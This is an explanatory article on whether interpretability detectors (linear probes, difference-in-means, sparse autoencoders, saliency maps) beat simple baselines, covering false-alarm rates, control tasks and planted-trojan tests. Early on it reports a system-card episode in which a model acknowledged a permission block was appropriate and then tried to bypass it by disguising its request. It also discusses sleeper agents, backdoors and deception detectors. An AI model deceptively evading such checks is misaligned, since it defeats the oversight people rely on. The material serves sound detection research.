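# Beating simple baselines as a validation requirement for interpretability detectors

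## What detectors, baselines and safety commitments are

An interpretability detector is a procedure that reads an AI model's internal state and scores whether a stated property is present, such as the user intending harm, the model lying, or the model pursuing an objective its developers did not intend. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Since 2018, researchers have compared interpretability methods with simple baselines, which are methods that are simpler or need fewer resources and are given the same task. Several well-known interpretability methods did no better than the baselines. These results also matter outside the field, because AI developers have begun to promise particular safety measures if particular evidence of danger appears, and a detector's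 output could be such evidence.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model, gives an example of such evidence. In one of a few rare episodes, an automatic check stopped an earlier version of the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to bypass it by disguising the request. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during such episodes and found features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. They took this as a sign that the model was aware it was acting deceptively, even where its visible text left this unclear.

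Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model if a detector that reads its internal signals shows it deceiving its testers. Suppose also that a far simpler detector, which a researcher can train in minutes, would have picked out the same episodes at least as well. The developer then has to decide what the more elaborate detector adds, and whether either is good enough to act on.

Reading only the outputs would be simpler still. The usual reason for also examining a model's internals, given in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is that the model might produce harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning is misaligned.

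### Activations and the methods that read them

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, typically thousands long, for every word or piece of a word. These lists are the model's activations. One such list, written h, is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Most detectors rely on the hypothesis that concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space.

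A linear probe is the standard way to look for such a direction. Its score is

s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. To fit the probe, a researcher collects examples with and without the property, labels them, runs the model on them, records the activations and lets an optimiser choose w and b so that the scores separate the two groups. The usual training loss, as the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) sets out, is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The model itself stays frozen throughout. Researchers took up probes in the 2010s to ask whether sentence length or syntactic categories could be recovered from a layer, and Barez and colleagues caution that the presence of information in a network does not by itself settle what one may conclude from it.

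Difference-in-means finds a direction without an optimiser. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) writes the direction as θ = μ¹ − μ⁰ and the score of a new activation h as θ·h. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, and deceptive examples averaged (4, 1) and honest ones (1, 2), the direction would be (3, −1). A new activation (4, 2) would score 10, close to the deceptive average's score of 11 and far from the honest average's score of 1. The method needs very little data and computation. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a direction for correct answers that takes fifty labelled examples to compute and one dot product to apply.

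The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a more ambitious tool. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large learned dictionary. An encoder f turns the activation h into a much longer list z = f(h), most of whose entries are zero or close to it. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = b + Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the common training objective, which the network minimises on average over many activations:

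‖h − b − D f(h)‖² + λΩ(z)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. Ω(z) is a penalty that grows as more entries of z become active, often the sum of their absolute values, and λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted against accuracy. Some designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of entries for each input. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. Researchers hope that a latent will correspond to one human concept, but the objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so they have to test separately whether a latent means anything in particular.

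Linear probes and difference-in-means both need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, which is much of its appeal, since it might find a property that nobody had thought to label. There are two ways to use one to detect a stated property. The first is to train an SAE probe, which does need labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) rank the latents by how much their average activity differs between positive and negative examples, keep the top 16 or 128, and fit a linear classifier on those. The second is to trust the description that a researcher, or more often another language model, has given a latent after looking at texts that activate it. These descriptions can be wrong, so a latent with "concealment" in its description may not track concealment. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent described as "names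 of researchers and scientific authors" picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most comparisons in this literature use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC). It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a detector gives three deceptive transcripts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The deceptive transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible deceptive-honest pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But to raise an alarm, the user has to pick a threshold, and the false-positive rate (the share of negative examples that the detector flags) depends on that threshold.

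| Threshold | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the AUROC because it does not depend on any one threshold, which is sensible for ranking methods but less helpful to someone who must act on an alarm. For example, two detectors could both have an AUROC of exactly 0.99 but make different errors. Detector A scores 1% of honest transcripts above every deceptive one, and detector B scores 1% of deceptive transcripts below every honest one. Both rank everything else correctly. With a suitable threshold, B catches 99% of the deception with no false alarms, while A cannot catch any deception without also flagging 1% of the honest transcripts.

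When a property is rare, even a false-positive rate of 1% can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If a developer scans a million transcripts and one in 10,000 is deceptive, there are 100 deceptive transcripts and 999,900 honest ones. A detector that catches 90% of the deceptive ones at a false-positive rate of 1% raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Yet this detector would be excellent by research standards, with an AUROC of about 0.995 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

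Counting the alarms does not solve the problem either. A wholly honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million transcripts, and chance typically moves that figure by about 100 in either direction, enough to hide the 89 extra alarms from the deceptive transcripts. A safety commitment triggered by any single alarm would be worse, since it would take effect for every model, honest or not. For half the alarms to come from deceptive transcripts, the detector would have to keep its 90% catch rate while flagging only one honest transcript in about 11,000.

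Detectors can easily score high on test cases. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that linear probes reached an AUROC above 99% on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave harmfully when a hidden trigger appears. The probes' training examples were as generic as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes or no. Researchers call models built with a deliberate flaw "model organisms", and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

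### What a comparison with a baseline can show

The phrase "beating the baseline" covers at least three tests, though writers on detectors often treat them as one. A detector can pass any of them while failing another.

In a random control, the researcher replaces learned parts of the method or the model with random ones and repeats the measurement. If the result hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the model had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to saliency maps, which are images that mark the parts of an input supposedly responsible for a model's output. They compared the maps from a trained network with those from an untrained network of the same architecture. For a probe, the simplest random control is a direction drawn at random. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses one to check a probe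 meant to detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The researchers built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts, and in small samples even a random direction can show some association with the property.

Randomising the labels catches a different fault. A probe is itself trained, so a flexible one may do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore trained probes on control tasks that, by construction, only the probe itself could learn. They defined selectivity as the gap between a probe's performance on the real task and its performance on the control task.

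A control's usefulness depends on what it holds fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) concerns probes that predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when researchers transplant them. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position unchanged. All 50 real probes at the layers they studied still scored higher than the controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

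Such a check is a low bar. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the check for saliency maps as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet.

Comparing a detector with a trivial method that ignores the model tests only whether the detector reads the model at all. Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector, an image filter that uses no information from any network, yet produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The counterpart for text is a TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) classifier, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in the given text and rare elsewhere. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it is more accurate than both this kind of text classifier and always guessing the more common answer.

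Chance is too low a baseline here. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, points out that a model able to produce both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere, so an accurate probe is to be expected. Its best probe reached 0.97, but the informative figure was the 17-point margin over what surface features of the input could explain.

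That margin varies a good deal. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that word statistics alone detected sycophantic answers from Google's Gemma model with an AUROC of 0.91 on matters of opinion and 0.97 on matters of fact, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe. On Meta's Llama, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found that their word-statistics classifier performed significantly worse than their probe. If the two scores are close, the probe's score is not evidence that it found anything more than wording, though this doesn't prove that the probe relies on wording. If the probe clearly wins, shallow features of the text are not enough to match it, but the information may still be present in the text, since the model computes its activations from that text.

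The remaining comparison, with a simple baseline, helps determine whether the method is worth using. The baseline may also read the model, and it can be a linear probe, difference-in-means, or a prompted classifier, which is a language model asked whether a text shows the property. For a fair comparison, Lamsiyah and colleagues want SAE probes and ordinary probes to have matched information, and Kantamneni and colleagues ask researchers to put as much effort into tuning the baseline as into the new method. The latter also simulate a practitioner who chooses the best available method on validation data, first without SAE probes and then with them, and measure whether the final result improves.

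A detector can provide that kind of improvement without winning outright. McKenzie and colleagues found that many combinations of a probe with another detector did better than either alone, although one pairing, with a small prompted model, did much worse than the probe by itself. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders performed worse than linear probes as detectors, a result Kantamneni and colleagues also reported.

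An SAE finding can be true even if the SAE detector loses to a linear probe. If the detector has beaten its random control and the word counts, it is probably detecting something real, though the probe is the better choice in practice. Comparing the two requires a known target and labels for it, whereas Lamsiyah and colleagues allow that a dictionary of latents may still help researchers explore beyond predefined tasks. In the imagined Mythos-like case, the probe exists only because somebody had already thought of looking for deception.

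### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky (2024) defines if-then commitments as promises that once a model can do some dangerous thing X, its developer will have matching safeguards Y in place, delaying deployment or further development if necessary. He calls X the tripwire capability. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

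Conditional commitments are attractive because people who disagree about how soon danger will come can still agree on what to do if it does. Karnofsky acknowledges that the science is immature, and he does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks along these lines by the time he wrote.

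His "if" is a capability, something the model can do, but it could also be something the model does or is inclined to do. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical promise, written in 2020, to pause development once an AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The "if" could also be an interpretability finding, which concerns the model's internals. Such a promise would read roughly: if this detector, run on inputs of this kind, flags this property more often than a stated rate, the developer will take this action. Every term in it needs a number or a definition, and the choice of threshold and rate has to account for how rare the property is.

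A detector's negative result is also harder to interpret than a failed capability test. Karnofsky explains that most current capability tests use a task strictly easier than the feared one. For example, a model that fails to answer questions about biology is unlikely to be a useful adviser on biological weapons. Detectors have no such ordering, so a negative result is reassuring only to the extent that researchers have shown that the detector flags known cases, which are mostly model organisms. Karnofsky's other safety margin is a "buffer" that triggers the promise when the tripwire is merely near. For a detector, this would mean a lower threshold and more false alarms.

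*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) favours using interpretability for evaluation, but its scorecard makes it doubtful that any method is ready for that role. The paper grades four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power, and none meets all three standards. It rates probing as reproducible and "maybe" on the other two, and it rates sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility.

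Detector evaluations could borrow one feature of capability testing, the control group. In the ideal experiment in Karnofsky's paper, a control group of novices has search engines and textbooks but no access to the model, so the experiment measures only what the model adds. A detector's score includes no such comparison, so whoever drafts the safety commitment would have to require one.

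## 2018 to 2023: saliency maps tested against random models and edge detectors

The early comparisons tested saliency maps for image classifiers, networks that score a picture for each category in a fixed list. A saliency map is made for one picture and one of its scores, and its bright pixels are supposed to mark what drove that score. In an example from the slides for the talk on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a trained network labels a photograph of a small bird "junco", and the map is supposed to show the evidence for that label.

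Researchers hoped that saliency maps would help developers debug their models, satisfy regulators and uncover bias. For example, if the map for "boat" highlighted the water but not the hull, the developer would learn that the network had picked up a shortcut. But nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on, so researchers had no correct answer to check the maps against and often judged them by eye. A map that outlines a bird looks convincing to anyone who expects the bird to matter, whether or not the network used it.

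Many of these methods start from the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S would change if each pixel of the picture x changed slightly. Raw gradients look grainy, so researchers devised refinements. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network like the ordinary gradient but discards negative values, which gives a much cleaner picture. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients is similar, but averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that still has a spatial layout and produces a coarse blob over the important region. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that blob by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

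### Replacing the weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. Their networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" first drew a map from the trained network. It then replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and drew the map again. It repeated this for each layer below, keeping the layers above it random, until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps in Inception v3. A second version of the test randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

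The researchers compared the maps with several similarity measures. The Spearman rank correlation ranks each map's pixels by value and compares the two rankings. They computed it once with signed values (a pixel can count for or against a label) and once with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of the edges in each region. To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 pictures with pure noise, and every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

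The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. The paper's appendix gives a medical example, a network that estimates a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones. The guided backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with random weights, which could not estimate age, so a radiologist could not rely on the map to see which features of the bone had driven the estimate.

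Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. After several blocks of the network had become random, the outline of the bird was still visible and the rank correlation on absolute values was still high. With the signs included, however, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the image stays visible whatever the gradient is. For a handwritten digit, the black background is dark in every map because its pixels are zero. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes if the test keeps the signs.

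### Shuffled labels and the edge detector

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. The shuffled labels had no relation to the images, so the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it cannot have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

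Gradient maps again changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into less connected patches. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, as a plausible explanation would. Integrated gradients maps mostly changed sign but kept the digit's shape. The researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate one, even though the network had been trained on random labels.

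The comparison with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, helps explain these failures. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar in the study to the edge detector's output and the least sensitive to randomisation.

Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the architecture, using a network with a single layer. It slides a 3 × 3 filter w over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

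∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_m a_(i+k, j+m) · w_km

where l is the network's output, k and m run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured region all the a's are equal, so the gradient is the same from one pixel to the next. At an edge, some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient changes. Edges therefore show up in the map even if the filter is random.

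"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" presents its tests as checks to run before using a method. The paper was meant as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". It says that a map that doesn't depend on a model's weights may still reflect the architecture, but is useless for debugging that particular model.

### Objections to the random-network test

Some of the failures may be due to the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. Maps that represent the trained and untrained networks correctly would then both highlight the digit, and so would match. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object.

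In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained model learns and which pictures the researcher tests, so the effect of the model on the map has to be assessed task by task:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map for picture x and model M, M_t is a model trained on task t, M′ is the random model, and Λ(x) is the effect that training has on the map. The 2018 test corresponds to a sum over natural tasks only.

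Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks for which the correct map was known and was unlike anything an untrained network would produce. In one, half of the digits were missing their lower part, and the network had to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, each image contained two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a certain group of categories determined the label. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation maps and ordinary gradient maps highlighted the right object and looked clearly different from the random network's maps.

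The paper shows this with example maps compared by eye instead of with similarity scores, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. These cases are less useful to someone working with ordinary photographs, where guided backpropagation still gives nearly the same map for a trained and a random network. Such a map cannot show what training added, even if it happens to be correct. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between the two methods, since both pass on the new tasks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) generalises the point, arguing that no such check can evaluate a method independently of the task.

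The same confounding could affect detectors for language models. If the deceptive test transcripts differ from the honest ones in some obvious way, even a random network's activations may separate them. The random control would then match the detector's score even if the detector were sound, and the test would need harder cases.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) started from a case where two tests of saliency maps gave conflicting results. The researchers replaced the 30 regions that a map rated highest with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the network's score fell. A faster fall meant that the map had better identified what the network used. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it had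 failed the random-network test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that five of the paper's six authors had helped to invent, also did substantially better than those three methods.

One cause is the similarity measure. For two maps A and B, part of the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole expression. The calibration in the 2018 paper already pointed to this, since two independent noise images had an SSIM of 0.00023. A "saliency method" that ignored the model and returned fresh noise each time would therefore pass almost perfectly. Raw gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain their good scores. The choice of measure matters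 for Grad-CAM too: on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed as high as that of the two methods that failed.

The other cause is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map will leave the lake dark whether or not the upper layers are random. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, one ten times as active as the other. When the more active group's contribution is positive, the chance that the less active group contributes more is at most about 3%, by a formula that Binder and colleagues derive. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 categories still correlated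 with the original ones. A faithful map should change little in that case, so it would score poorly on the test.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change if the model's behaviour does, but they would use the randomisation test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They acknowledge that their own blurring test is limited because partly blurred pictures are unlike anything in the training data. The test also lacked a simple baseline such as an edge detector. An edge detector might have done well, since blurring an object's edges probably harms any classifier, so it is hard to say how much of guided backpropagation's success came from tracking the network.

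### Control tasks for probes

Language researchers had a similar worry about probes. A probe that recovers parts of speech from a network's activations may simply have memorised which words are nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* uses control tasks to measure how much a probe could memorise this way.

Hewitt and Liang created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which stayed fixed. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, every "dog" in the data counted as an adverb, whatever the sentence. No rule connects the words to their tags, so a probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training data. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

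They tested probes on ELMo, a language model of 2018, with these results for its first layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate. The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points, but this advantage is hard to credit to ELMo because the large network is also much better at memorising. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer learned the random rule slightly better than the grammar (93.0% against 92.3%). Dropout, the most common way to limit a probe's flexibility, did not reliably help, but using far fewer hidden units did.

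Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. The linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is which, rather than because it represents parts of speech better.

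The control task has critics. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting a language model reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had shown the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that random labels test only the probe, when the representation may also contain the information needed to learn them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure directly penalizes probes that need a lot of data or complexity, and the researchers found that they did not have to tune it for selectivity.

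Control tasks are still in use. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe selectivity and say that when it is low, one cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* includes a control in which all the states at one position get the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by detecting each state's position in the text.

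Linear probes later became the baseline that more elaborate detectors had to beat, but Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that the baseline needs checking too. Even their linear probe got 71.2% of random tags right, so it can learn arbitrary labels for many individual words. If certain phrases occur mostly in the deceptive examples, a linear probe could learn the phrases. A new detector that loses to the probe on similar examples may have lost because the probe learned their wording, and the ranking could change on text from another source.

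### Searching for planted faults

Comparing a saliency map with one from a random network tests whether the map depends on the model, but not whether it helps anyone find a problem. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether maps help in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, using trojans, faults that a researcher plants by tampering with the training data. They pasted a small patch into one in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. After training, a smiley emoji patch anywhere in a picture made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Since the patch causes the error, a good saliency map for that answer should highlight the patch.

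They ran 16 standard methods on 100 pictures containing such patches, with two different networks, and correlated each map with a mask of the patch's true position. The baseline was an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, consistently beat it. Five other methods did somewhat better than it on average, and the paper reports no such advantage for the remaining ten.

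Occlusion is a black-box method, meaning that it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Six of the 16 methods worked this way, by altering the input, and five of them beat the edge detector on average. The other ten used gradients, which depend on the network's internals, and only the plain gradient beat it. Casper and colleagues warn, however, that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations.

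The result depends heavily on the score. An earlier scoring of the experiment used the average pixel-by-pixel distance between map and mask, and added a second baseline, a blank map of zeros. By that measure, most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion lost to the blank map almost every time. Average distance favors the blank map because the mask is zero outside the 64 × 64 patch, which covers only about 8% of a 224 × 224 picture. A map with the value 1 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else has a correlation of 1 with the mask, yet its average distance from the mask is 0.092, compared with 0.082 for the blank map. The blank map can't be scored by correlation at all, since the correlation of a constant image is undefined. Anyone who requires a detector to beat a baseline therefore also has to fix the score in advance, because the same experiment may count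 as a success or a failure depending on the score.

The saliency methods also had the advantage of pictures that already contained the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown fault would not have. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine tools that generate images of a suspected trigger from scratch. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people chose correctly 47% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Two tools were no better than guessing.

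*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) covered a wider range of faults. It used 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 12 normal ones that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For each picture, Denain and Steinhardt divided the average distance between the abnormal model's map and the normal models' maps by the average distance among the normal maps. A ratio well above 1 means the abnormal model's map is unusual. A method counted as detecting an abnormal model if the model's ratio, averaged over 50 pictures, was higher than that of every normal model.

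All the methods detected most of the models with drastic changes, such as training on very noisy images. But those changes also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary test images, so a developer could have noticed them by checking the accuracy, which is cheaper than any map. Subtler faults gave the following numbers of detections. ("Caricatures" are synthetic images that show what a layer responds to in a picture.)

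| Method | Backdoor (6 models) | Label printed on training images (4) | Missing category (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A backdoor is a trojan. The models in the next column were trained on images with the category's number printed in a corner. No method detected the model trained on blurred faces or any model trained without images from a particular category.

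Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the maps were most unusual on the pictures where the model misbehaved. For backdoors, the four saliency methods identified these pictures with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00. But across all methods and faults, 54% of the AUROCs were between 0.4 and 0.6, which is indistinguishable from chance with 40 pictures of each kind. For missing categories, only 2 of 33 AUROCs exceeded 0.7.

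The researchers in these experiments knew what they had planted. Finding a fault is harder in practice, because the developer may not suspect it. Denain and Steinhardt cite a later paper by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), which found that explanations of a model's decisions cannot uncover spurious correlations that the user does not already know about. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia partly from a hospital's stamp on the X-ray. A doctor who suspects this can check whether the saliency map highlights the stamp, but a doctor who doesn't would have to notice a faint bright spot in the corner and realise that it matters.

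### How much a pass is worth

A method's result on the random-network test was a poor predictor of how well it detected planted faults. Guided backpropagation had failed that test and Grad-CAM had passed it, yet in Denain and Steinhardt's main results guided backpropagation detected more of the backdoored models (four versus three) and more of those trained on printed labels (two versus one). The ranking on backdoored models depended on which separate image network was used to measure distances between maps. With a different network, guided backpropagation detected only one backdoored model, while Grad-CAM still detected three.

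Researchers still sometimes conclude too much when a method passes the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new image classifier with built-in saliency maps and applies the layer-by-layer randomisation test to them. The maps changed considerably, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights. A map could depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong pixels, and maps of random noise would have changed just as much. The same limit applies to the random controls that researchers later ran on sparse autoencoders.

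Failing a test with a planted fault is stronger evidence against a method than failing the random-network test. When researchers plant a fault, they know on which pictures the model behaves abnormally, so a method that shows nothing unusual on those pictures has missed something real. In the random-network test, nobody knows how different the correct maps for a trained and a random network should be. Denain and Steinhardt also made their planted-fault tests easy on purpose. Their normal models were almost identical to one another, and in half of the backdoored models the tampering affected 30% to 50% of the training data. They therefore put little weight on a pass, but treat a failure as strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough.

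## 2024 and 2025: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up any quirk that happens to separate its positive and negative training examples. Researchers hoped that a probe restricted to a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents would be less prone to this. If the latents matched the concepts a model uses, the probe would have little to rely on except the right concept, and it should keep working on unfamiliar text. In 2024 and 2025, several teams compared the two kinds of probe and reached different conclusions.

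### A slight advantage on bioweapons prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) reported a mildly encouraging result from Anthropic. They trained classifiers on either raw middle-layer activations or SAE latents to separate harmful from harmless prompts on subjects related to bioweapons. They tested both kinds on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data so that the dictionaries would contain finer biological concepts. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

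A model computes an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a classifier of whole prompts has to select or combine them. The simplest choice is to use only the last token's activation, which can carry information from everything before it. Another option is max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value in the prompt.

With max-pooling, the latents roughly matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic prompts. But on a "human" dataset, last-token activations beat max-pooling in the smaller model, and raw activations slightly beat latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues suspect overfitting, because max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and the synthetic prompts contained misleading cues. This is a serious concern for monitoring real users, whose prompts are not synthetic.

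The latents beat raw activations most clearly on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. On these prompts, the AUROC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for raw activations. Bricken and colleagues still call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable where performance matters more than the particular benefits of latents.

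### 113 datasets and the quiver of arrows

Measuring how often latents help requires more than one subject and a handful of datasets, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions included whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind had published for the Gemma 2 models.

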